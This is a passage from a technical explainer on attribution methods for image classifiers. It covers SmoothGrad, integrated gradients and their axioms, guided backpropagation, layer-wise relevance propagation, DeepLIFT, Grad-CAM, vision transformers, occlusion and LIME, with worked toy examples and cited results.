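Saturation is harder to fix by adding noise. On the toy classifier at (1, 1), a noisy copy has a slope of 1 only if the noise lowers the sum of the inputs from 2 to below 1. The sum of the two noise values has a standard deviation of σ√2, which is 0.71 for σ = 0.5. The sum of the inputs then falls below 1 in about 8% of copies, so each averaged derivative is about 0.08. For σ = 0.2, the top of the recommended range, this happens in one copy out of 5,000, so a run with 50 copies would almost certainly return exactly 0 for both the fretboard and the pickups.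 More noise would help, but it would also obscure the photograph.

The figure of 0.08 is correct for a slightly different classifier. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju describe SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed model, which averages the original model's output over noisy copies of the image. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed toy classifier outputs about 0.975 at (1, 1) instead of 1, and its output is still rising gently there.

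Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye because they knew of no accepted way to measure the quality of a map. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, especially where the object had a uniform background. Some display choices also affect how a map looks. They capped the values at the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels would otherwise set the colour scale and leave the rest of the map almost black.

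Later measurements are mixed. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared six methods on six image classifiers in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped with the outlines of objects better than those of integrated gradients on all six classifiers. But when they revealed the pixels of an image in the order each method ranked them, the classifier's confidence rose most slowly for SmoothGrad, again on all six.

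### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Gradient times input, another simple repair, multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is w_i·x_i, the amount the pixel adds to the score. In the investment example, this product turns the slopes into dollar amounts. On the toy classifier, it works for weak evidence. At (0.3, 0.3) both slopes are 1, so each input gets 0.3, and the two add up to the output of 0.6. At (1, 1) both slopes are 0, so each input still gets 0.

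Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values tends to produce maps that look sharper than plain gradient maps, but part of the sharpness comes from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a hard edge between black and white in the picture can show up in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. A pixel with a value of 0 always gets a score of 0, so if black is 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

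### Integrated gradients

SmoothGrad averages gradients around the photograph, where the toy classifier is flat. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages them along a straight line from a baseline to the photograph. With a black baseline, the images on this line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. The attribution of input i is

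IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫_0^1 ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

where x' is the baseline, F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the input travels. With a baseline of 0, this is gradient times input with the slope averaged over the whole journey.

For the toy classifier, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the point (1, 1) runs through (α, α). The two inputs add up to 2α, so both slopes are 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which makes the average slope 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the line, so the fretboard and the pickups each get an attribution of 0.5, and these add up to the output of 1.

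A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) · Σ_k ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

With ten steps, the toy classifier's slopes are 1 at the first four points and 0 at the other six, so each input gets 0.4. The total is 0.8, a fifth less than the output. With 50 steps, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error below 5%, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off.

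In each tiny step along the line from x' to x, the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of slope times distance moved. Integrated gradients adds up each pixel's contributions separately, so the pixel totals sum to the whole change in output, F(x) − F(x').

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on what seemed to be a few lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests that the network responds to a lesion's boundary. The method also exposed a flaw in a chemistry network. Several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions although they had different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

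### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, so they justified integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output at the photograph minus the output at the baseline.
- **Sensitivity(a):** if the photograph and the baseline differ in a single input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero attribution.
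- **Sensitivity(b):** an input that the function ignores gets 0. Other authors name this property "dummy".
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their layers.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble of models that vote.
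- **Symmetry preservation:** two inputs that play the same part in the function, and have the same values in the photograph and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

"Sensitivity" in this list has little to do with sensitivity analysis. The gradient even violates Sensitivity(a), because it gives the fretboard 0 when the toy classifier's input is (1, 0). Integrated gradients gives the fretboard 1, because the slope is 1 along the line until the end.

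The definition assumes an output between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. This avoids the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found with class scores. It also makes a baseline with an output near 0 easier to find, and with such a baseline the attributions add up to nearly the whole output.

Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness. Suppose the path first raises the fretboard from 0 to 1 and then the pickups. The output reaches 1 before the pickups appear, so the fretboard gets 1 and the pickups get 0, which still adds up to 1. A 2004 economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project implies that methods built on such paths are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues added that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

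Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a method may also average over several paths. For the function min(x_1, x_2), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the full output of 1 to x_1, because x_1 is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input. Raising the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Later work, including *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), derives integrated gradients from other sets of axioms. But Sarpong and Commey observe that each of these derivations fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms don't establish whether brightening a given photograph from black is a sensible comparison.

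### What the baseline hides and the path adds

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels an attribution of 0 whatever their gradients are, because the factor x_i − x'_i is 0 wherever the photograph matches the baseline. A classifier could recognise an electric guitar by its black pickups alone, and the map would still leave them blank. A white baseline would fix this for the pickups, but white pixels would then get 0.

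Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should have an output close to 0 and contain no signal of its own. The first condition is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope can score 0 for "elephant", yet using it as the baseline would fill the attributions with traces of the microscope. Black images and images of random noise usually meet both conditions. The researchers prefer black because it may give visually cleaner edges.

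A separate problem is that some images along the path, such as a photograph at 5% of its brightness, are unlike almost anything in the training set. The network's gradients for those images may have little to do with how it treats normal photographs. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) links artefacts in the maps to baselines that lie far from natural images. Sundararajan and colleagues raised much the same objection to tests that alter pixels, where the score may drop because the network has never seen such images. The objection also applies to their own path, though less strongly, because a dim photograph still looks like a photograph.

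The third weakness is that noise accumulates. Myana and colleagues tracked the output along the path for 100 ImageNet photographs. On average, it was flat at first, then changed quickly, then levelled off. The flat stretches add almost nothing to the total, but individual pixels can still have large positive or negative slopes there. If one pixel's attribution rises by 0.3 and another's falls by 0.3, the sum stays the same, so a map can satisfy completeness and still be full of noise.

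Averaging along the path also does little to reduce the noise from randomness in training. In the experiment by Woerl and colleagues, integrated gradients raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the 18-layer network from 0.59 to 0.70, and adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients gave 0.68. This is expected because both methods average over images, while the noise comes from differences between networks.

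### Other baselines and other paths

The simplest remedy for a biased baseline is to use several baselines and average the maps. With one black and one white baseline, every pixel differs from at least one of them. Expected gradients draws its baselines at random from the data. Completeness then holds in a modified form. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the attributions add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines.

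With expected gradients, the map now shows why this photograph scores higher than a typical one, so evidence that typical photographs also contain gets little credit. Suppose the baselines for the toy classifier are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all equally likely. Only (0, 0) has an output of 0, and using it as the baseline attributes 0.5 to each input. The other three already have an output of 1 and attribute nothing. The average attribution is therefore 0.125 for each input, and the two add up to 0.25, which is 1 minus the average baseline output of 0.75. Expected gradients also needs many more passes through the network.

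Other remedies change the path. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Guided integrated gradients moves only the pixels with the smallest slopes at each step, so that the path avoids regions where the output is steep and irregular. Myana and colleagues object that this throws away useful slopes along with the noise. On their six classifiers, the guided path did worse than the straight line in a deletion test, which measures how fast the output falls as pixels are removed in order of their rank in the map. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, found the opposite on three other ImageNet classifiers. Whether the guided path does better evidently depends on the networks and on the details of the test.

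Kim and colleagues' own method has the broadest experimental support among the recent refinements. They attribute the noise to the straight-line path, which introduces coarse shapes and fine texture at the same rate, although networks respond erratically to fine texture. Their path introduces the coarse shapes first. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, separates the difference between photograph and baseline into layers, from the strongest pattern to the weakest. In natural photographs, the strong layers hold large shapes and the weak ones hold texture and noise. The path fades in the layers in that order, with some overlap, and becomes a straight line again if they overlap fully.

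Kim and colleagues compared the methods by revealing and removing pixels in ranked order. Their score was the average confidence during revealing minus the average during removal, and a higher score is better.

| Path (ImageNet photographs) | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
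| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

On each of two further sets of photographs, one of pets and one of flowers, the spectral path came first with two of the three networks. It also came first in three other tests: one that retrains the network after removing pixels, one designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the class, and, on average, one that checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. The main reason to take the result seriously is that such different tests agree, though all the results come from the team that designed the method. The spectral path takes about 16% longer to compute than the straight line.

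The method still uses a fixed baseline, normally black, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation. It also satisfies only part of the symmetry axiom. They prove that if quarter turns and reflections of the image don't change the classifier's output, then turning or reflecting the image turns or reflects the attribution map in the same way. But two interchangeable pixels of equal brightness can change at different rates along the path, so they can receive different attributions.

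A November 2026 method by Myana and colleagues keeps the straight-line path but changes how the change in output at each step is divided among the pixels. At each step, it squares each pixel's gradient, divides it by a constant τ and applies softmax across the pixels to get their shares. In their tests, its maps were on average about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method, and overlapped better with the objects. On tests that reveal or remove pixels, its average lead was only 0.44%.

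Part of the stability comes from the formula itself. When the squared slopes are small compared with τ, the shares are almost equal, and a map that gave every pixel the same number would be perfectly stable. The formula also violates Sensitivity(b), because softmax never returns 0. If the toy classifier had a third input that it ignored, the slopes while the output is rising would be 1, 1 and 0, and the recommended τ of 3 would give shares of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. Integrated gradients would give the ignored input no credit.

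## Guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients average ordinary gradients over many altered copies of an image. Guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM each use a single, modified backward pass. Guided backpropagation discards part of the signal at every ReLU. Relevance propagation passes back shares of the class score instead of derivatives. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels.

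### Three backward rules for a ReLU

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in a photograph activates a given feature map. The method keeps one activation, sets the others in that layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse. At each ReLU, the deconvnet applies another ReLU to the signal passing backward, so that the reconstructed feature maps, like the originals, contain no negative values. One feature map responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the deconvnet showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

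Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a deconvnet does the same calculation as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet blocks it where the signal itself is negative. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) blocked the signal where either was negative and named the method guided backpropagation. They needed a new method because the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling.

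Let z be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from the layer above. The ReLU then passes back:

- **Backpropagation:** R if z > 0, otherwise 0
- **Deconvnet:** R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- **Guided backpropagation:** R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Suppose one pixel feeds four ReLUs, each with a weight of 1. The pixel's value in the map is then the sum of the values the four ReLUs pass back.

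| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input z in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Signal R from above | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | |
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Deconvnet | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The true derivative is −0.1, so brightening the pixel slightly lowers the score. The other two rules give the pixel a positive value because they drop unit C, the only active unit that counts against the class.

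Both altered rules can miss inputs that affect the output, as the toy classifier shows. Its output is 1 − h, where h is the ReLU that measures the remaining doubt, so the signal reaching the ReLU is −1. Both rules block this negative signal, so the fretboard and the pickups get 0 for every input, even at (0.3, 0.3), where the classifier isn't saturated and both derivatives are 1.

### Why guided maps look sharp

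Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines instead of the plain gradient's scattered dots. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that much of this crispness comes from the input image. They proved that in an untrained network with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is chosen.

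Their network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of weights that produces the class scores. A random filter w is active on an image patch y if the weighted sum w·y is positive. Any single active filter looks like noise, but the average of many active filters points in the direction of y, because everything unrelated to the patch cancels out. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive weights only, so the sum resembles the patch, and the sums for all the patches together resemble the photograph. The plain gradient adds up the same filters with weights that are negative as often as positive, so the resemblance to the patch cancels out too and only noise remains.

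The averaging works well because the filters are small. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error in the average below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit would have to match the whole image. In an experiment on small images, Nie and colleagues got a worse picture from 70,000 such units than from 64 convolutional filters.

The deconvnet ignores which ReLUs were active, so in the same random network it returns noise. With max-pooling, it returns the image too, because the recorded positions of the maxima indicate which filters matched which patches. This fits what Springenberg and colleagues saw when they tried the deconvnet without max-pooling.

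Training makes the recovery partial. Filters that detect edges, for example, block patches without edges, so a guided map of VGG-16, a trained 16-layer network, shows the animal but loses much of the background. The map therefore reflects something the network has learned, but something that has little to do with the class. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random for each, and measured how much the maps for the two classes differed. Plain gradient maps differed far more than guided ones. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal and the guided map hardly changed. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that guided backpropagation also fails tests that randomise the later layers.

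The proof covers only random weights, and its extension to trained networks relies on approximations, but the experiments on VGG-16 are consistent with it. I would use a guided map to see which details get through the convolutional layers, not to find out why the network scored "electric guitar" above "Labrador". Implementations also differ in which ReLUs use the altered rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested it both on every ReLU and only on those in convolutional layers.

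### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The deconvnet also has a problem of scale. Nothing keeps the total signal constant from layer to layer, so a few large values can determine most of the map, according to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts from the requirement that the total stay the same. The class score is the relevance of the output. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, and so on down to the pixels:

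S_c = Σ R_j (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R_i (pixels)

This property, called conservation, isn't enough by itself to make an explanation sensible. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute contributions gives 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2 but don't show that the second input counted against the class.

A better rule divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions. If unit i has activation x_i and a weight w_ij to unit j, it contributes z_ij = x_i·w_ij. All the contributions to unit j and its bias b_j add up to z_j. The relevance that unit j passes to unit i is

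R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

and R_i is the sum of what unit i receives from all the units it feeds. The bias takes a share of b_j / z_j, so in a network with biases the pixels' total usually differs from the score.

A network with two hidden neurons and no biases shows the steps. It has two pixels, u = 1 and v = 2:

n_1 = max(0, 2u + v) = 4

n_2 = max(0, −u + 2v) = 3

S = 2·n_1 + n_2 = 11

1. The neurons contributed 8 and 3 to the score, so these are their relevances.
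2. Pixels u and v each contributed 2 to n_1, so each gets half of its relevance, which is 4.
3. Pixel u contributed −1 to n_2 and v contributed 4, for a total of 3. Pixel u gets −1/3 of the relevance of 3, or −1, and v gets 4/3 of it, or 4.
4. In total, u gets 4 − 1 = 3 and v gets 4 + 4 = 8, which add up to 11.

Dividing by z_j causes trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, so the two inputs get 500 and −499 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant that keeps the denominator away from 0:

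R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

The constant absorbs some relevance. With ε = 1, for instance, n_2 would pass back −0.75 and 3, losing 0.75 units of relevance.

The alpha-beta rule avoids the near-cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their sums. (Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of this one.) With α = 1 and β = 0, n_2 passes all 3 units of relevance to v. With α = 2 and β = 1, it passes 6 to v and −3 to u. When β is above 0, relevance is conserved only if the neuron has contributions of both signs. Neuron n_1 has only positive ones, so with α = 2 it would pass on twice its relevance.

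Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend α = 2 and β = 1 for sharp heatmaps, though they say no single rule suits every model. Montavon and colleagues report that a non-zero β makes the maps sparser. The β = 0 rule has a firmer theoretical basis because it follows from a Taylor expansion of each ReLU around a point where its positive inputs have shrunk until its output is almost zero. On VGG-16, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found no clear difference in faithfulness between the β = 0 rule and a variant of the α = 2, β = 1 rule, but the variant located objects better.

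Relevance is a share of the score, so it makes sense to add it up over a region. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the bounding boxes of objects in 20 classes. Most of it lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas.

### When relevance propagation is gradient times input

For ordinary ReLU networks, the basic rule turns out to be a method the field already had. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, followed relevance from an output unit k through a hidden unit j to an input i. If both units are active and their biases are in the denominators, then z_j = x_j and z_k = x_k, so the path carries

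(x_i·w_ij / x_j) · (x_j·w_jk / x_k) · x_k = x_i · w_ij · w_jk

The activations x_j and x_k cancel, leaving the input times the product of the weights. That product is the derivative along the path. In the two-neuron example, the derivatives of the score are 3 for u and 4 for v. Multiplying them by the pixel values 1 and 2 gives 3 and 8, as before.

Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence for the epsilon rule in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with ε small enough to ignore. It doesn't extend to the alpha-beta rule, which gave different numbers for n_2. With other nonlinearities, even the epsilon rule behaves differently, because it effectively replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. At an input of 0.01, a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 at an input of 0, has a slope of about 0.25 but a ratio of about 50. Ancona and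 colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful maps for such networks. They suspect the cause is these huge ratios, which concentrate the attributions on a few features.

Because of this equivalence, the epsilon rule assigns the fretboard and the pickups scores of 0 when the toy classifier is saturated, as gradient times input does.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as the remedy, adds a reference input, much like the baseline in integrated gradients. It runs the network on both the photograph and the reference, then explains the difference between the two outputs. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of a nonlinearity g with its average slope between the two inputs:

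m = (g(z) − g(z_ref)) / (z − z_ref)

With (0, 0) as the reference for the toy classifier, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so m = (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5. The fretboard and the pickups each get (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same result, but DeepLIFT doesn't have to integrate along a path. DeepLIFT is equivalent to the epsilon rule when the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and its nonlinearities output 0 at 0.

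Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests, but not in networks that multiply activations together. Their counterexample is max(0, x_1 − 1) · max(0, x_2), whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1). DeepLIFT as they describe it attributes 1 to each input, for a total of 2. Products need their own rule, and the 2016 version by Shrikumar and colleagues included one that attributes 0.5 to each input here. Such products are central to transformers, though they mattered little in convolutional classifiers.

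### Grad-CAM

Near the pixels, gradients are detailed but noisy. Near the output, a network's units respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects. The last convolutional layer is a compromise, because its feature maps still record where in the image each response occurred. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their attribution map there:

1. Run the network on the photograph and keep the last convolutional layer's feature maps, A^1, A^2 and so on.
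2. Backpropagate the class score, but only as far as these maps.
3. Average the derivatives over the Z positions of each map to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to 0: L_c = max(0, Σ_k α_k·A^k)
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly.

Suppose two feature maps have four positions each, and one responds to strings and the other to fur. For "electric guitar", the averaged gradients give the string map a weight of 0.5 and the fur map a weight of −0.4. For "Labrador", the weights are −0.2 for the string map and 0.6 for the fur map.

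| Position | Strings | Fur | "Electric guitar" map | "Labrador" map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Grad-CAM gives the two classes different maps because it keeps the signs of the gradients until the last step. Fur lowers the guitar score, so it gets a negative weight and is removed from the guitar map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for the two animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained.

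Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. In the Grad-CAM paper's test, 43 online workers saw maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and tried to name the class each map was for. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with the deconvnet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so the workers learned essentially nothing about the class from guided backpropagation, and not much from Guided Grad-CAM.

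Grad-CAM maps are class-specific but have low resolution. In VGG-16, the grid has 14 by 14 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A Grad-CAM map can separate a guitar from a dog, but it may not separate the pickups from the strings above them. An earlier layer may have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found the resulting maps less class-specific.

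Guided Grad-CAM only appears to restore the lost detail, because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which tends to reproduce edges whatever the class. Selvaraju and colleagues take the stripes in its map for "tiger cat" to be important for the prediction, but the stripes would probably appear even if the network had recognised the cat by its ears.

Averaging the gradients loses information too. The weight of 0.5 for the strings map could come from derivatives of 2, 0, 0 and 0 at the four positions. The bottom-left position would still get 0.5 in the guitar map, although the score doesn't respond to strings there. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), avoids this problem because it only works on networks that average each feature map and compute the class scores directly from the averages, which makes the derivative the same at every position. For such networks,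 Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, up to a constant factor. Other networks have to be rebuilt and retrained before CAM can be used on them, and doing this to VGG-16 raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

A coarse map can still reveal a mistake. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

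The Grad-CAM paper's test with an altered photograph of a boxer dog and a cat is harder to interpret. The network labelled the photograph "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, and gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which the paper presents as robustness. The map correctly showed where the remaining evidence for a boxer was, but someone who saw only that map would not know that the network had chosen "airliner".

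### Vision transformers

The attention weights of a vision transformer seem to provide a ready-made heatmap. The network represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Many versions also have a class token, from which the network computes the class scores at the end. In each layer, attention weights determine how much the class token takes from each patch. One can display these weights as an image or combine them across layers with attention rollout. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes rollout as a chain of matrices. For each layer, rollout averages the attention weights of the parallel attention units, or heads, into a matrix A_L, adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connections, and multiplies the result by the matrix accumulated from the earlier layers.

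An attention weight shows how much of a patch's content the class token takes in, but not how that content affects a class score. Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.8 and patch B a weight of 0.2. If the full content of A would add 0.5 to the "electric guitar" score and that of B would add 4, then A contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and B contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, twice as much with a quarter of A's weight. For "Labrador", the contents might be worth 2 and −1, so A contributes 1.6 and B contributes −0.2. The attention weights are the same in both cases because the network computes them before it has any class scores. Attention rollout has the same limitation. By the last layer, each token has also mixed in information from other patches, so it no longer represents only its own part of the image.

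Relevance propagation can take the contents and the class into account. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) credits Chefer, Gur and Wolf with explaining transformers through relevance instead of displaying attention. Their method passes relevance back through the attention layers and skip connections, and is designed to keep total relevance constant.

Attention is difficult to attribute because it multiplies weights by token contents, and both depend on the image. Gradient times input counts such a product twice. If a weight of 0.8 multiplies a content of 0.5, the result is 0.4, and the method credits 0.4 to each factor. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, divides the product's relevance between the two factors so that the total stays the same. It then carries the weights' share back through the softmax that produced them and divides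 it again between the queries and keys, the two sets of numbers that the network multiplies to compute attention.

Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes the opposite problem by making relevance vanish. It subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the output unchanged, so the gradients times the inputs add up to 0. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* avoids this by holding the standard deviation constant during the backward pass, which makes the layer linear. For GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that many transformers use, it distributes relevance as it would for a ReLU.

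Relevance can also be lost at the input. Transformers use positional encodings, numbers that represent each patch's location, because their architecture does not otherwise account for where a patch lies. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier methods lost the relevance belonging to these encodings, and adds it to the map. Maps made from the positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP. They also covered whole snakes, birds and sharks, where AttnLRP highlighted a few patches. A network may rely on only a few patches, however, so the more complete look of these maps is weak evidence for the method.

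Grad-CAM needs less adaptation. The patch tokens of a late layer form a grid, and each component of the token vectors serves as a feature map across that grid. If the class scores depend only on the class token, the patch tokens output by the last layer don't affect the scores, so their gradients are 0 and the map is blank. Grad-CAM must then use the patch tokens from before they last feed into the class token.

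Many newer transformers depart from this standard design by restricting attention to small windows, merging patches between layers or replacing softmax attention with a linear form that takes less computation. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable across all the families. Attention rollout relies on every patch being able to attend to every other, Grad-CAM needs a spatial grid near the output, and relevance propagation needs a new rule for each new component. HiLRP breaks components into basic operations and gives each operation a rule that conserves relevance, so new designs don't require new derivations. The paper reports that simply extending the older rules to these designs can make the relevance vanish or grow beyond the score it is supposed to divide.

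## Occlusion, LIME and other methods that alter the image

Unlike relevance propagation, which needs a backward rule for every operation in the network, methods that alter the image need only the network's outputs. Zeiler and Fergus described the simplest of them in the same paper as the deconvnet. To test whether the classification depended on the object itself or on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across a photograph, reran the classifier at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class.

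One photograph showed a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. When a square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not reliably show which part of the image matters for the class.

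The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Covering some parts of the image raised the score, which they read as a possible sign of a competing class. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, objects that the grey square is arbitrary, since one could equally use a circle or a blur. The method is also slow, because each position of the square needs its own run of the classifier. A 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 image has 21 × 21 = 441 positions.

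Hiding one square at a time can miss redundant evidence. On the toy classifier at (1, 1), hiding either part alone leaves the score unchanged, but hiding both reduces it to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that perturbing inputs one at a time fails here just as the gradient does. A larger square could cover both parts, but it would also cover whatever lies between them.

Occlusion does better than the gradient at (1, 0) because it attributes the whole output to the fretboard. But it can attribute too much when a classifier requires both parts, as min(x_1, x_2) does. Covering either part then removes the whole output, so occlusion attributes all of it to each.

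### LIME for images

LIME hides many regions at once, in random combinations, and works out afterwards how much each one mattered. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the software does this by default:

1. Divide the photograph into d superpixels with an algorithm named quickshift, which groups pixels that are close in both position and colour.
2. Prepare a replacement for each superpixel, filled with that superpixel's average colour.
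3. Create 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of keeping its original pixels (z_j = 1) or getting its replacement (z_j = 0).
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the chosen class.
5. Give each copy a proximity weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
6. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the class probability from the on-off values z_1, …, z_d.
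7. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive weights in the surrogate, usually five.

The proximity weight depends only on v, the share of superpixels that a copy keeps:

π = exp(−(1 − √v)² / (2 × 0.25²))

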